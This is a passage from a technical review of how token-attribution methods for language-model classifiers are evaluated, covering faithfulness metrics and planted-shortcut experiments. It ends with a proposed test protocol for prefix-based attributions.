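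In the current version of the paper, Grad-ELLM led on average comprehensiveness and no method dominated sufficiency. Methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. In the first version, Grad-ELLM instead led on average sufficiency with both models, while random scores came first on comprehensiveness with Mistral (0.548 against 0.491 for Grad-ELLM). Part of Grad-ELLM's lead in the current version may come from tuning, because Huang and Chan used the same measures to choose how many layers to combine for each dataset and model.

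They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add 5% of the tokens at a time, most important first, and record how often the predicted label differs from the original. The table gives averages over the three classification tasks with Llama, and its soft scores come from the first version.

| Method | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) | Soft comprehensiveness (higher) | Deletion (higher) | Insertion (lower) |
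|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.480 | 1.040 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.336 | 0.299 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Input × gradient | 0.398 | 0.765 | 0.265 | **0.144** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.668 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.280 | 0.246 | **0.286** | 0.150 |
| Grad-ELLM | **0.502** | **1.065** | 0.269 | 0.175 |

The soft tests rank the methods in nearly the reverse order of the other two tests. Random scores come second in both soft tests and last in the other two. Value Zeroing does worst in the soft tests and best in the deletion test. Huang and Chan attribute Grad-ELLM's weaker insertion results to its many similar scores, which a little noise can misorder. This explanation can't account for why random scores, which contain no information about the text, do so well in the soft tests.

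This may be partly because the Hellinger distance covers the whole vocabulary. If a prompted model starts writing a sentence instead of a label, its output changes a lot, even if it would have given the same label. Any removal that disrupts the model's output therefore raises Soft-NC, whether or not it removes evidence for the class.

Dividing by $H_0$ can also distort the averages. On BoolQ with Llama, comprehensiveness was 2.46 for Grad-ELLM and 2.38 for random scores, while no method exceeded 0.43 on the film reviews. Values above 1 mean that blanking some of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it. This can happen when $H_0$ is very small because the model gives nearly the same answer to a blank text as to the original. Grad-ELLM leads on Llama over all five tasks, but without BoolQ, Value Zeroing would be ahead, with 0.80 against 0.78.

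In another experiment, they stored the attention weights from the original text and reused them for the changed text. A missing word could then affect the information taken from its position, but not the attention weights. With the weights fixed, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models, so their good results in the ordinary soft test may come partly from attention shifting in response to the blanks. But fixing the weights also hides some real effects, such as when a word matters because it shifts attention to another word.

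Random scores also did worse on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where they came last on sufficiency (0.510, against 0.619 for last-layer attention) and fifth of eight on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM scored highest on comprehensiveness, but only slightly above attention (0.420 against 0.416).

Film reviews are difficult for any test that removes a few words, because they often repeat the same opinion. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked tokens in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and compared how well each method's top tokens disrupted and recovered the answer. For input times gradient, the gap between the two results was 29 points on questions about a passage but less than 2 on IMDb. Most methods did much worse on IMDb than on the other tasks.

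Faithfulness tests often disagree outside language models as well. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that four tests for image classifiers ranked attribution methods differently. It also cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong method that outscored leading ones.

### Evidence planted in the text

A more direct check is to train a classifier to rely on a known word and see whether the explanation finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with BERT and an LSTM. They invented new tokens, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and let the tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of rule:

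- **Single token:** one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the class only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the class depends on which comes first.

They then checked that the classifiers used the rules. The classifiers scored close to 100% on texts containing the planted tokens, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens on SST-2 that were planted. It counts only the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others.

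| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for one model can fail on another, and a method that works with a single token may fail with two. The length of the gradient has no sign, but it worked almost perfectly on BERT.

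The experiment also shows that the choice of mask can affect the result. LIME's 0.88 for BERT's token-in-context rule came from replacing words with the "unknown word" token, which was used in fine-tuning. Replacing them with BERT's own mask token, which was not used in fine-tuning, gave 0.62. In the other eight combinations of text and rule, the results for the two masks differed by at most 0.08.

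The single-token rule should be easy for SP-PI, because the class logit is likely to jump at the planted token. The ordered pair would be a more revealing test. Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from the pair into ordinary texts of both classes, so the first token alone is weak evidence of the class. A decoder might therefore change its prediction mainly at the second token, and SP-PI would then assign the first token little importance even though the class depends on both.

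Two projects from 2025 apply planted-evidence tests to decoders. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B to react to a trigger in the text and measure what share of the attribution falls on the trigger. *XAI-Units* also includes small networks that apply known rules to tabular data. In one of these networks, some inputs add the same amount to every class logit, so they should score zero. SP-PI would fail an equivalent test on text if it explained a single logit instead of the difference between two.

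Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one actor's name only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones in the training data. They trained GPT-2 to answer with a label word at the end of a prompt. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, but accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor replaced the original one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor.

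These names are ordinary text, so swapping one for another leaves a natural review and largely avoids the objection about strange inputs. The swap also measures how much the name matters in each review, which is more informative than knowing only that it should rank first.

Using a few attention heads that strongly affected the label, they built a new attribution method called Head-based Token Attribution:

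$$s_i = \sum_{(l,h)} a^{(l,h)}_{T,i}\;\mathrm{LD}\bigl(h^{(l-1)}_i\, W^{(l,h)}\bigr).$$

The sum runs over the selected heads. For each head, $a_{T,i}$ is the attention from the last position to token $i$, $W$ is the matrix the head applies to the token's vector, and $\mathrm{LD}$ is the resulting difference between the two label logits. The method reads label information at an earlier position and an earlier layer at the same time, whereas SP-PI uses only the last layer.

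Eshuijs and colleagues tested on 1,000 reviews whether the scores could distinguish the planted name from a random one. Their method and LIME both did this better than integrated gradients. Their method needs one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 when the selected heads were switched off, which confirms that these heads were responsible for much of the effect.

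Like SP-PI, the method can wrongly credit a token for information from earlier tokens. In the rating "4/10", it gives more credit to "10" than to "4", because the vector at "10" is the first that can combine both numbers. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a final full stop could get credit for information from the whole sentence.

Tests without planted evidence can also reveal bias in an explanation method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* trained BERT and ModernBERT on 20-token texts with random labels. Since no position was informative, an unbiased method should put its top score at each position about 5% of the time. On ModernBERT, the length of the gradient was strongly biased towards the first position, while integrated gradients was more even across positions but scored full stops higher than commas. Both models are encoders, but the same test would quickly show whether the choice of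 starting value biases SP-PI towards the first word of a text.

### A test for prefix-based attributions

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested SP-PI or MP-PI with planted evidence. The protocol below combines the methods above and adds checks for the particular weaknesses of prefix-based attributions.

1. **Train the classifier on the changes that the test will make.** Some training texts should break off early and others should contain masked words. The explanations then apply to this classifier, so it is best to use the same one in practice.

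2. **Use a different mask from the method's own.** The test should delete the hidden words or use a trained mask token instead of MP-PI's "...", and should check whether both choices lead to the same ranking of methods.

3. **Move sentences around.** In reviews whose sentences make sense in any order, one can put the same sentence first, in the middle and last. The classifier may respond differently to each order, so a change in a sentence's score is not necessarily an error. One has to compare it with the effect of deleting the sentence from the reordered review.

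4. **Plant evidence early and late.** Actors' names are suitable because one can swap them without making the text strange. The test should also include pairs of words that matter only together, at different distances from each other.

5. **Compare with scores that ignore the words.** One baseline should be random and select the same number of words as the method. Another should depend only on position, for example by giving the highest score to the first sentence and the lowest to the last.

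The third and fourth steps need early positions because SP-PI is always right about the last one. Suppose that a review praises its subject several times, and one moves the sentence "The ending is wonderful" from the end to the start (invented numbers):

| | Sentence last | Sentence first |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the logit when one deletes the sentence | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| SP-PI score | 0.6 | 2.4 |

When the sentence comes first in the review, it also gets credit for praise that the rest of the review repeats. A test that puts evidence only at the end of the text would miss this.

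The position-only baseline matters because decoders favour certain positions even when the words are scrambled, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* found. A method could therefore do better than random scores just by reproducing this pattern, without identifying the words that influenced the predicted class.

The protocol is practical for SP-PI. Placing one sentence at each of ten positions in a ten-sentence review takes ten runs for the scores, plus one for the review without the sentence, since deleting it leaves the same text every time. For 500 reviews, that is 5,500 runs. MP-PI would need 20 runs for each order, or about 100,000 in total. The test would also be worth repeating on several copies of the classifier trained from different random starting points, because *Explanation Bias is a Product* found that position preferences varied between copies.
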